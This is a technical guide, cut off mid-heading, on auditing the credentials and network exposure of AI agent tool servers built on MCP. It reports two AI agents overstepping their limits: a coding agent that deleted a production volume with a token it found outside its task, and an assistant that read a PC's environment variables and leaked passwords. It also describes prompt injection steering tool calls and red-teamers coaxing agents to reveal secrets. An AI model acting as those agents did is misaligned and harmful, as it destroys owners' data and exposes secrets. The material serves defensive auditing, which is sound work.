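# Auditing the credentials and network exposure of AI agent tools

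## What an agent tool holds and what it can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal that a person has set. The model only produces text. To read a file, look up a customer or send an email, it uses agent tools, which are functions such as "fetch this page" or "query this database" that other software runs when the model's output contains a call to them. A tool server is the process that provides these functions and carries out the calls.

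Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, calls it the de facto standard for this purpose. When the protocol's maintainers announced its current revision in July, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but even if actual use is far lower, a great many tool servers are running.

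Most of those servers have to log in to another system, and all of them are on a network. Anyone who can call a tool can therefore make some use of its credentials and network position. An audit establishes who can use them and to what extent.

### The path of one call

The *Architecture overview* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three parts: a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. Servers provide the tools. For each server, the host creates one internal client, which maintains the connection.

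Suppose an employee in accounts asks an assistant which customers in Ohio are behind on their invoices. Before she typed anything, the host had sent each connected server a `tools/list` request and received the name, description and input format of every tool. The host now gives the model this catalogue along with her question. The model's output names a tool, `query_invoices`, and fills in the arguments. (It picks the tool on the strength of free-text descriptions that, as Shen and colleagues stress, the protocol does nothing to validate.) The host may pause here to ask for her approval, because the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page makes consent and security policy the host's job. Then the client sends the call. Without its version and capability fields, the message looks like this:

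```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_invoices",
    "arguments": { "state": "Ohio", "status": "overdue" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "desk-assistant", "version": "2.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This message contains a tool name, two arguments and the name of the client software. It does not contain the employee's name or anything that would give access to a database.

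The tool server runs the function, which opens a second connection, from the server to the database. The server logs in with a credential, a password stored in its own configuration. The employee has never seen that password, and it was never in the model's input. The database accepts the login and returns the rows, which travel back through the server and the client to the model.

The database checked only the server's password, not the employee's own database rights, if she has any. If that password also permits deleting tables, only the code of `query_invoices` prevents its callers from deleting them.

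A call over HTTP can carry an access token, but that token only grants access to the tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page requires servers to accept only tokens meant for them and forbids them to pass along any other token. A server that follows these rules therefore needs a separate credential for the target system.

### Credentials given and credentials found

A configured credential is a key, token or password that somebody deliberately gave to the tool server. It sits in a settings file, an environment variable or a secret store, and the person who put it there can usually identify it.

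An ambient credential is one that nobody gave the tool but that it can obtain from where it runs. A process ordinarily inherits the environment variables of the process that started it, including cloud keys that a developer set months ago for another purpose. A process that runs under a person's account can usually read the SSH keys in that person's home directory. A process on a cloud machine can also query the metadata service, which provides information about the machine and can issue its temporary credentials. The service is at 169.254.169.254 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists that address as a place from which an attacker can extract cloud credentials. This can work even if nobody stored a secret in the tool, as long as an operator has attached a role to the machine.

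The line between what a tool holds and what it can reach is unclear in practice, partly because the specification tells servers that run as local processes to take their credentials "from the environment", which also contains everything else that anyone exported. A server that needs one key for an issue tracker may start with three others as well.

Either sort of credential has an effective permission, which is what it can do on the target system, whatever its label. A database account called `reporting_readonly` can write if an administrator once granted it write access and forgot to revoke it. Tokens have the same problem. A token's scopes state what its bearer may do, and the Model Context Protocol guidance warns against wildcard scopes such as `files:*` and `admin:*` because whoever steals such a token gets far more access than the original task required.

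### Local servers and networked servers

MCP has two standard ways of connecting a client to a server, which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls transports. With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a child process on the same machine, and they exchange lines of text. The server opens no port, so no other machine can connect to it. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process at a web address, and clients send each message as an HTTP request. A file-access server that Claude Desktop launches on a laptop is a typical stdio server. The error-tracking company Sentry runs a typical HTTP server on its own platform for many clients at once.

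An HTTP server needs protection that a stdio server does not, but the specification requires little of that protection. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which browsers attach to show which site a request came from. This check blocks DNS rebinding, in which a website's name is switched to a local address so that a visitor's browser connects to a server on the visitor's own machine. It does not block a script, which can omit the header. The specification only recommends authentication, and only recommends that a server on a personal machine listen to that machine alone. Its authorization rules are optional. A server can therefore conform and still answer anyone who reaches its port. A direct caller also bypasses the host, so no approval dialog appears.

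Stdio deals with all of this, and the maintainers recommend it for local servers because it lets only the client call the server. But it doesn't limit the connections that the server itself opens.

| How the server runs | Who can send it a call | Where it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| stdio child process | The client that started it | Wherever the machine can |
| HTTP, on the local machine only | Any process on that machine; also a web page, if the server skips the `Origin` check | Wherever the machine can |
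| HTTP, on all network interfaces | Any machine with a route to it, unless authentication or a firewall stops the call | Wherever the machine can |

The last column changes only if somebody adds a sandbox or a firewall rule for outgoing traffic. On a developer's laptop connected to the company VPN, "wherever the machine can" may include the staging database, the internal wiki and the build system. People tend to answer questions about both incoming and outgoing connections with "It only runs locally", which is a fair answer only for incoming ones.

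### Two kinds of authority on loan

A tool server lets its callers act with its credentials, as the invoice example showed. It also lets them act from its position on the network, which is easier to overlook. Many internal services, such as an admin panel on a private address or a Redis database that listens only on its own machine, require no password because their operators assume that anyone who can reach them is allowed to use them. A tool that connects to such a service on a caller's behalf gives the caller that access, even if the caller could not reach the service directly.

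An attacker can abuse this position through server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server send a request to a destination that its operator did not intend. The attacker supplies an address such as `http://192.168.1.1/admin`, the server fetches it from inside the network, and the attacker receives the reply, or sometimes just the error message. If the address is that of the metadata service, the reply may contain cloud credentials, giving the attacker those as well as access to the network. The Model Context Protocol guidance discusses SSRF mainly as a danger to clients, because a malicious server can choose several addresses that they fetch while setting up a login. The danger seems at least as clear for a URL fetcher, meaning any tool that connects to an address chosen by its caller, because the caller supplies the address in normal use and needs no trick to do so.

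Lending an agent a tool's credentials or network access creates what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permissions, and no way to keep them apart.

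The same story applies, with little change, to a tool server in place of the compiler and a tool argument in place of the file name. Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day somebody added the permission. A review of source code alone therefore cannot clear a tool, because the same function may be harmless with one credential and disastrous with another. Hardy also doubts the obvious patch, a check for the forbidden file name, because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory. The same doubt applies to lists of forbidden addresses in URL fetchers.

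In the Tymshare case, the compiler's user typed the file name himself. An agent tool's arguments come from a model, whose output depends on everything in its input, including any web page, email or support ticket it has just read. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and proposes treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, an agent with tools contains two deputies in a row, the model and the tool server. Someone who writes a web page can therefore influence the arguments a tool server receives without ever connecting to it, even if the server uses stdio and has no port.

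### One account for everybody, or each user's own

How much a confused deputy can give away depends heavily on whose account it uses at the target. The simplest arrangement is a service account, which belongs to the software and serves every caller. All callers then have the same permissions at the target, usually enough to cover whatever any of them might need, and the target's logs show the same name for all of them.

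The security blog post *Why MCP security is different* goes further and claims, too broadly, that an MCP server cannot know which user started a call. An HTTP server that follows the authorization rules receives a token, which can identify the user when the client acts for a particular one. The claim does hold for servers that skip authorization, as the bare message shown earlier illustrates. But even a server that identifies its user correctly may log in to the database with the shared account. The user's limits then apply only if somebody has accurately rewritten them in the tool's code.

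The alternative is delegated access, in which each user authorises the tool to act with that user's rights. Salesforce, the customer-database company, describes this design for its hosted MCP servers in *Security Best Practices*. Salesforce says that every call runs with the permissions of the person who authorised the connection, down to individual fields and records. It also says that the audit trail identifies that person and that there are no service accounts. If that is right, a salesperson's agent cannot read a record that the salesperson cannot read. This is a vendor's description, but an auditor can check it in a few minutes with a low-privilege test user and a record that user should not see.

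Delegation limits what an agent can reach, but an administrator's agent still has an administrator's rights, and injected text can still direct how the agent uses them. The consent step can also fail, and the Model Context Protocol guidance describes one such failure as a confused deputy problem. A tool server that connects clients to another company's service may use a single fixed identity with that service while letting any new client register with the tool server. When a user first approves the connection, the service stores a cookie recording the consent. An attacker can then register a client and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the tool server's own authorization code goes to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges that code for access tokens to the tool server and can then use the other company's service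 through it as that user. The tool server can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client.

### The three questions of the audit

For any tool server, then, an auditor has to find out:

1. What does it hold? This covers configured and ambient credentials and the effective permission of each.
2. Who can call it? The answer is its inbound exposure: the set of people, machines and agents that can get a call through.
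3. Where can it connect? The answer is its outbound reach: the set of addresses to which it can open a connection.

An organisation that already keeps a register of its secrets has made a start on identifying what an agent tool holds. A register lists what people deliberately stored, so it tends to miss ambient credentials, and it records a credential's label more reliably than its effective permissions.

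Even a perfect register doesn't answer the other two questions. Two tool servers with the same database password have identical entries, even if one runs over stdio on an analyst's laptop and the other listens on every network interface of a shared machine and asks for no token. Anyone in the building can use the password through the second server without knowing it. A URL fetcher that needs no key has no entry, so an auditor who works from the register will never open its file. If the fetcher runs on a cloud machine with a powerful role, it may be the most dangerous tool the organisation has. An auditor can test what it can reach on the organisation's own systems by asking it to fetch a canary, a harmless test server that the auditor owns and that records any contact, and checking whether the request arrives.

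## Listing the tools and the credentials they hold

An auditor starts the inventory from the tools rather than from a register of secrets. The auditor lists the tool servers, identifies the credentials each server holds or could pick up from its environment, and then checks with the issuing system what each credential permits.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a tool. MCP servers count, as do functions built into an agent program, such as a command shell. Agent skills, which are easy to forget, are bundles of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when needed. They can work without a tool server. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that many agent programs run skills directly on the user's machine, where the scripts can read environment variables and credential files. Any skill that logs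 in to something therefore belongs on the list.

### Where to find the tool servers

No single place lists every tool server. The six below overlap, and each has its own gaps.

| Where to look | What an auditor finds there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Client configuration files | Servers that somebody set up in a desktop assistant or code editor, with the start command and often the key | Servers that a home-made agent starts from its own code; connections saved in a hosted assistant's account |
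| Running processes | Servers running at that moment, with their arguments and operating-system account | stdio servers whose client is closed; overnight jobs; machines that are off |
| Container and cluster definitions | Shared, long-running servers, with their mounted secrets and service accounts | Containers that somebody started by hand; most laptops |
| Build pipelines | Agents and tools that run for a few minutes after each code change | Pipelines in personal or contractors' repositories |
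| Identity-provider consents | Applications that employees have allowed to act for them, with the scopes | Tools with static keys; consents given through another company's own login |
| Outbound traffic logs | Machines that contact model providers or target systems, declared or not | Idle tools; tools that connect only to their own machine; traffic from outside the company network |

Configuration files are the natural place to start, because one file may name ten servers. Some code editors also read these files from project folders, so searching only home directories may miss some.

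Hosted assistants may leave nothing on a company machine. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a customer who connects a security product to Microsoft Security Copilot gives Copilot a password, an API key or OAuth client details, which Microsoft stores on its own servers. An auditor has to look for such connections in the assistant's administration console.

A stdio server runs only while its client is open, so one snapshot of running processes on a Friday evening will find very little. Several snapshots across a working week will find more. A process's command line may contain a key, so the auditor's own output is sensitive.

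Build pipelines are worth searching carefully, even though they run only briefly. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses what the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from 6,943 machines after their users or build jobs installed infected software packages. Of those machines, 59% were build runners, the shared machines that test and package code, so a search confined to staff laptops would have missed more than half of them. The percentage does not describe companies in general, because the malware reached only machines that installed those packages.

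Traffic logs can reveal tools that nobody declared, but they don't always show what opened a connection. A connection from a laptop to the customer database produces the same log entry whether it came from an agent or from an analyst with a spreadsheet. The auditor can usually tell which it was if the company's endpoint software records the process that opened each connection; otherwise, somebody has to ask the analyst.

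The auditor should note every place where each server turned up, because those notes are needed at the end of this procedure to estimate what is still missing.

### Configured credentials

The next step is to search both the server and the client for keys that somebody deliberately gave to each server. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* distinguishes credentials set on the server, in its code or at start-up, from those set in the client's configuration.

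On the client's side, the security firm Trail of Bits found long-lived keys stored in plain text (*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025). On macOS, every account on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Users also typed keys into the chat, and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved those conversations in files that every account could read. One community-written server for the design tool Figma had both problems, since it accepted the user's token through a tool call and then wrote it to a file that other accounts could read. Vendors may have changed the permissions since these observations in April 2025, but these are still the places to search for credentials.

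A key in a server's own code does not appear in any client configuration. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a spreadsheet server whose published source code contained a working key for Google's Gemini model. Such a key may well belong to whoever wrote the server. If so, the company using the server cannot look up the key's permissions in an account of its own, and it is sending work through a stranger's account.

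Searching code alone isn't enough for skills either. Chen and colleagues took a random 10% of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials, and confirmed leaks in 520 of the 17,022 sampled. In 76.3% of cases, they could detect the leak only by reading the written instructions together with the code. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the issues caused by carelessness. A developer prints a token to check that it works, the agent program captures everything the script prints, and the token ends up in the model's input. Agent logs and saved conversations therefore belong in the search.

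### What the surveys of credentials counted

Several groups have counted the credentials of MCP servers. Their headline numbers differ widely, mostly because the groups drew different samples.

GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, searched public GitHub repositories and found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working ones and PostgreSQL connection strings 14%, according to GitGuardian's summary page, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). The company partly blames official set-up guides, which show users how to put a key directly in the configuration file.

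The sample consists of files that people published, presumably mostly by mistake, and GitGuardian does not say how many configuration files contained no secret. The count therefore shows that the practice is common without giving a rate. The secrets outside the 8.8% could still be harmful, because an outsider cannot test the password of an internal database. GitGuardian estimates that a team that deals only with validated secrets misses 46% of the critical ones.

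For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring those with many stars, and used a language model to classify the servers from their README files. His employer, Astrix Security, sells products for managing such credentials. The model classified 88% of servers as needing credentials, 53% as using static keys or access tokens, and 8.5% as using OAuth, the standard by which a user grants an application limited access without handing over a password. It could not determine the credential type for 26.4%. Among servers whose credential type it did determine, about 86% used static credentials.

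These percentages may not reflect what companies have installed, because a README describes the set-up its author recommends. Skverer concedes that the model was probably unreliable at judging whether a server needed a credential at all. He also puts his sample at about 19% of an estimated 20,000 real servers, or about 3,800, so the percentages are probably based on fewer servers than the headline figure.

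For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

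The difference between 8.5% and 30.45% does not show a year of progress, because the two studies measured different credentials. Zhou and colleagues recorded what a client must present to the tool server, whereas Skverer recorded what the tool server presents to the system behind it. A server that requires OAuth from its callers but logs in to a database with a static password would count as OAuth in the first study and as static in the second. An inventory has to record the two kinds of credentials separately.

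*Exposed by Design* (2026), another study of internet-facing servers, reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers with static keys, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%. The 22-point gap may come from how each group found its servers.

These samples justify searching for static keys first. However, they include no servers that are reachable only from a company's own network, so an auditor can't use them to get a base rate for the servers in an internal audit.

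### Ambient credentials

A tool server may have access to credentials that nobody gave the tool, because it can read whatever its operating-system account can read. The server's documentation will not list these credentials, so auditors need to search for them separately on each machine where a tool server runs.

**Inherited environment variables.** Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, used language models to examine the code and documentation of 296 popular MCP servers. By this count, 79.6% needed to read environment variables and 83.1% needed to open outgoing connections. The models' output matched the researchers' own reading of 48 servers on 96.5% of individual judgements. One maintainer told the researchers that permission to read the environment should cover only the variables a server uses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes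 that many agent frameworks tell developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

Some clients pass only a few harmless variables to the servers they start, and others pass everything. An auditor should therefore look at the running process. On Linux, this command prints the names of the variables with which process 4182 started, without their values:

```bash
cut -z -d= -f1 /proc/4182/environ | tr '\0' '\n'
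```

It does not show variables that the program loaded later, for instance from a `.env` file, so the auditor has to check for those files too. File-access logs won't show whether a tool has already read the variables because, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains, a script that reads environment variables leaves no trace in the file system.

An agent may read its environment variables without any attacker prompting it to. *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read the environment variables of the whole PC instead and leaked live passwords.

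**Cached command-line logins.** Command-line programs for cloud platforms, code hosting and clusters save a login so that the user needn't repeat it. Typical places are `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.kube/config`, `~/.docker/config.json` and `~/.netrc`. The auditor can test whether the tool's account may open such a file without displaying its contents:

```bash
sudo -u toolsvc test -r /home/priya/.aws/credentials && echo readable
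```

After finding a credential in one place, an auditor usually needs to look for other copies. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, GitGuardian found each working secret in roughly eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, editor settings and build output.

**Mounted cluster tokens.** Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, places a token for its control system inside each container by default. Unless an administrator has turned this off, a tool server in a container holds that token even if it doesn't need it. The token is usually at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. Its permissions depend on the service account, which may have almost no rights or be able to read every secret in the cluster.

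**Cloud roles.** A role's temporary credentials may not be in any file, so the auditor has to look in the cloud account and list the role of every machine and sandbox that runs a tool. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a recent flaw in an Amazon toolkit for building agents. A researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found that a crafted package name could run commands inside the sandbox where an agent executes code. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, those commands could collect the role's credentials. The researcher got around Amazon's first fix, but Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

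### What NVIDIA's testers found in deployed agents

The AI Red Team at the chip company NVIDIA, whose job is to attack AI systems before others do, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which the company published in July 2026, names four weaknesses that recurred in the agents the team managed to exploit:

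- People could use the agent without any check that they should.
- The agent's tools allowed arbitrary code to run.
- Nothing restricted outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

Missing access control was the most common problem. Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered any authorised user of the internal network. If an agent logs in to the payroll system as Priya, and Tom can send it a message, Tom can act in payroll as Priya. In an inventory, this looks like the delegated access that Salesforce recommends, because the agent has Priya's rights. The inventory therefore has to record whose account each credential belongs to, so that a later test can compare that person with the people who can call the agent.

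NVIDIA's team found plaintext secrets in Git repositories, `.env` files, shell histories, `.netrc` files and environment variables. Some were OAuth refresh tokens, which can produce new access tokens long after the original one has expired. In some cases a network restriction stopped the testers from sending secrets out directly, so they coaxed the agent step by step into displaying them in the chat. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many failed, so an auditor can use the findings to decide where to look but not to estimate how common these problems are.

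Storing keys in environment variables is popular advice. GitGuardian recommends environment variables that a secrets manager controls, and Astrix offers a free program that fetches a key from a vault and places it in the server's environment at start-up. Both approaches keep the key out of the configuration file. NVIDIA considers environment variables reasonable if only the organisation's own code runs in the container, but an agent that can run commands there can print them. An auditor who finds no credentials in the configuration file should therefore not conclude that the server holds none.

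### The inventory record

Each credential gets its own record, because one tool may hold several. The following invented record describes the invoice tool from the earlier example, here running on a shared machine.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `query_invoices`, on tool server `finance-mcp` |
| Owner | Priya Nair, finance systems |
| Where it runs | Container on `fin-app-02`, under the account `toolsvc` |
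| Credential fingerprint | `7c41a9e2d05be09b` |
| How the tool holds it | Configured, in the variable `INVOICE_DB_URL` |
| Issuer | PostgreSQL database `billing-prod` |
| Account at the issuer | `reporting_readonly`, shared by all callers |
| Granted scope | "Read invoices", according to the request ticket |
| Effective permission | Reads all 61 tables; can change or delete rows in 4, including `invoices` |
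| Rights used in 90 days | Reads of `invoices` and `customers` |
| Expiry | None |
| Last use | 5 October 2026, from `fin-app-02` |
| Found through | Container definition; traffic log |

The owner should be a named person who can approve a change. "Platform team" is an entry that nobody will answer for.

The fingerprint identifies the secret without storing it, because an inventory of working passwords would be a valuable target for attackers. An ordinary hash (a fixed-length code that a program calculates from the secret) is safe enough for a long random token, but not for a password that a person chose, because a thief can hash millions of likely passwords and compare the results. A keyed hash such as HMAC-SHA-256 prevents this as long as the auditor stores the key separately from the inventory. The same secret always produces the same fingerprint, so if two tools' records have the same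 fingerprint, the tools share a credential. Temporary credentials change too often for this to work, so the auditor records the role or account that produces them instead.

A credential with "None" listed under expiry is a risk because it may keep working for years. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

Granted scope and effective permission have separate lines because an auditor who has only one box to fill will copy the label into it.

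### What a credential really permits

In 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental firms, ran into a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the company's cloud platform. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the token was created to add and remove custom web domains. It could also delete production volumes, and the agent used it to do so. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also describes a token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. Both accounts rely largely on Crane, who says that Railway gave no warning when it issued the token.

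Only Railway had the information needed to record the token's permissions correctly. A record based on the token's purpose would have listed "custom domains". This is generally true of credentials because the issuer decides what each one can do, so the auditor has to check permissions with the issuer, in four steps.

1. Identify the account behind the credential. Most issuers offer a harmless request that returns the name of whoever is logged in.
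2. List all the rights of that account, including those it inherits from groups, roles and defaults.
3. Confirm the result with one action that should succeed and one that should fail, on a test object created for the purpose.
4. Compare the rights with the issuer's log of what the account has actually done.

For the invoice tool, a database administrator can do most of the second step with one query:

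```sql
SELECT schemaname, tablename,
  has_table_privilege('reporting_readonly',
    format('%I.%I', schemaname, tablename),
    'SELECT') AS can_read,
  has_table_privilege('reporting_readonly',
    format('%I.%I', schemaname, tablename),
    'INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE') AS can_write
FROM pg_tables
WHERE schemaname NOT IN ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema');
```

The last column is true if the account holds any of the three writing rights, directly or by inheritance. The query does not cover the right to drop a table, which in PostgreSQL comes with ownership, so the administrator also checks who owns the tables.

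Other issuers also provide ways to check what a credential permits. In Kubernetes, `kubectl auth can-i --list` with the service account's name prints what that account may do in a given part of the cluster. AWS has a simulator for access policies and a report of when a role last used each service. On GitHub, an older type of token with the `repo` scope can write to every repository its user can write to, even if it was created for one small project. If an issuer provides no view of a token's permissions, the auditor can create an empty project there, make a token of the same type, and try the actions that the label seems to rule out. This test should not be run on production, because the token may be able to delete things.

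The comparison with actual use shows how much of the access is surplus. The invented account can read 61 tables and has read two. It can delete invoices and never has. These surplus rights are candidates for removal when somebody replaces the credential, but three things can make a needed right look unused:

- The log covers too short a period. A tool that closes the books in December looks idle in a 90-day window that ends in October.
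- The issuer does not log reads, or logs them only for an extra fee.
- Several tools share the account, so the log shows their combined activity and nobody can say which tool needed what.

The owner can usually settle the doubtful cases. A right isn't safe just because the tool has never used it, since an attacker who gets the credential could still use that right.

### Estimating how many tools are still missing

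Every inventory leaves something out, and an auditor can sometimes estimate how much. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose that an auditor finds 40 tool servers in configuration files and 30 in traffic logs, and that 24 servers appear in both. The auditor then knows of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different servers. The traffic logs contain 24 of the 40 servers from the configuration files, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all servers, then the 30 in the logs are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In one line:

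**40 × 30 / 24 = 50**

About four servers would remain to be found. Even if the method's main assumption holds, chance could make this estimate too high or too low by a few servers.

That assumption is independence, which means that a server's presence in a configuration file must not make it more or less likely to appear in the traffic logs. In a real company this is rarely true. Suppose there are 70 servers. Fifty run on company machines, and the other 20 run on contractors' own laptops, where the auditor can't search configuration files and from which no traffic crosses the company network. The auditor again finds 40, 30 and 24 of the company servers, so the estimate is still 50. The 20 contractor servers don't affect it because both sources miss them for the same reason.

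This kind of correlation inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. It seems to be usual, because well-managed machines tend to appear in every source and neglected ones in none. The true number is therefore probably at least the estimated 50.

The formula can also overestimate the number of leaks. GitGuardian found that 68% of the leaks inside companies in 2025 were only in code, 28% were only in tools such as Slack and Jira, and 4% were in both. For every 100 known leaks, 72 were in code and 32 were in the other tools, so the formula gives 72 × 32 / 4 = 576. That is nearly six times the known number, which is hardly credible. GitGuardian attributes the small overlap to companies keeping secrets out of code with a vault and then sharing the same secrets in chat. If so, a secret in one place is less likely to be in the other, which makes the estimate far too high.

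Failing to match records of the same server also inflates the estimate. If four of the 24 shared servers have different names in the configuration file and the log, the auditor counts an overlap of 20 and estimates 60 servers. Matching servers by machine, start command and credential fingerprint before calculating anything helps prevent this error.

A more direct check is to pick ten people at random, search their machines by hand, and count how many of the tool servers found are already in the inventory. If the search finds 12 servers and nine are in the inventory, the inventory covers roughly three quarters of the servers in use, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The auditor should draw the names from a list of people that includes contractors, because a list of company devices would leave out the same 20 laptops again.

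## Why deployed networks differ from the documentation

A tool server's documentation is usually accurate about who can call the server in the set-up its author had in mind, but the actual deployment may differ. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, for example, describes running a server for Vault, the company's secret store, on the user's own machine. The server uses stdio, or HTTP at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. If an administrator installs it on a machine that 40 people share, HashiCorp's warnings about prompt injection still apply, but its description of the network may not.

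Servers come to differ from their documentation in a few ordinary ways. An auditor who knows these ways can often guess where a statement such as "runs locally" is no longer true.

### How a local tool acquires a public address

An invented history of `finance-mcp`, the invoice server from the earlier examples, illustrates the process. Priya Nair writes it for her own use on her laptop over stdio, and puts "Runs locally, no login needed" in the README. This is true because only her assistant can call the server.

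Her colleagues want the tool too, so she copies it to `fin-app-02`, a machine where 40 people have accounts. The server still opens no port, but anyone who can read its settings file can now start a copy with the same database password. *Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla, points out that over stdio, the operating system's separation of processes takes the place of a login. That separation protects a laptop with one user much better than a shared machine.

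Starting the server by remote login is a nuisance, so Priya switches it to HTTP, which takes one start-up option in many MCP servers. The server now listens on port 8000 at 127.0.0.1. Before the switch, a colleague needed read access to the settings file to use the database password. Now any process on the machine, running under any account, can use the password by sending a request to port 8000.

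Next, the IT department puts the server in a container. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so nothing outside can connect. The usual remedy is to have the server listen on all of the container's network interfaces and to publish the port. In a Docker configuration file, publishing takes two lines:

```yaml
ports:
  - "8000:8000"
```

By default, Docker publishes the port on every network interface of the machine, so anyone with a route to `fin-app-02` can now call the tool. Writing `127.0.0.1:8000:8000` instead would have made the port reachable only from the machine itself. On Linux, Docker also adds its own firewall rules, which take effect before those of the firewall program ufw. An administrator who checks ufw may therefore see port 8000 blocked while the whole office can connect to it.

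A contractor then wants to try the tool from home and deploys a copy, including the password, on a hosting platform. Padilla lists Vercel, Railway, Fly.io, Render and Hugging Face Spaces as common choices. These platforms give each deployment a name that anyone on the internet can look up, and they don't require a login. Keeping the name secret offers little protection. Padilla looked for servers in several places, including the public logs of website certificates, which he searched for names containing "mcp".

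A hostname can also stay listed after its server is gone. The security company Ox looked up 5,095 hostnames from three public registries of MCP servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, over 2% no longer led to a server, and some of those were for sale. Anyone who buys one could receive calls from every client that still has it in its settings.

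A tunnel can make a tool server on a laptop public. A small program on the laptop opens an outgoing connection to the tunnel company, which assigns a public address and sends requests back along that connection. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop these requests, because the laptop opened the connection. The program passes each request to the tool server from the same machine, so the description "listens only on 127.0.0.1" remains accurate even though strangers can use the tool.

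*MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a server called `mac-bridge` that was apparently on someone's personal laptop and reachable through the VPN service Tailscale. It advertised a full command shell and clipboard access. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that Ox also found registry servers behind consumer tunnels.

A company may put a login on a reverse proxy, which accepts requests and forwards them to the servers behind it, and state in its documentation that all access requires a login. If port 8000 on the server itself is still open, callers can bypass the proxy and its login, which an auditor relying on the documentation could miss.

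### Authentication that exists but is off

Many servers support authentication but run without it because nobody turned it on. Padilla blames the defaults more than the developers. The MCP software kits leave authentication for the developer to add, and a one-line command can put a server online. He compares this with the early history of Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that shipped with open network listeners that many operators later had to close.

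An optional feature makes documentation misleading even if every sentence in it is correct. "Supports token authentication" describes what the software can do, whereas an auditor needs to know whether this copy, as somebody started it, refuses a call without a token. (The optional token of Grafana's server, which comes up in the next section, is a case of this.)

Turning the feature on may not be enough either. In his vulnerability reports, Padilla frequently found that servers with static tokens used predictable or empty values. A token could be empty if, for instance, the server reads it from an environment variable that nobody set.

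OAuth servers can have the same gap. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 servers that advertised OAuth and let client programs register themselves automatically. They discarded 32 of these, under 3%, because the servers required no authentication. Anyone who had read only what those 32 servers published about themselves would have recorded them as protected.

### What the MCP specification requires

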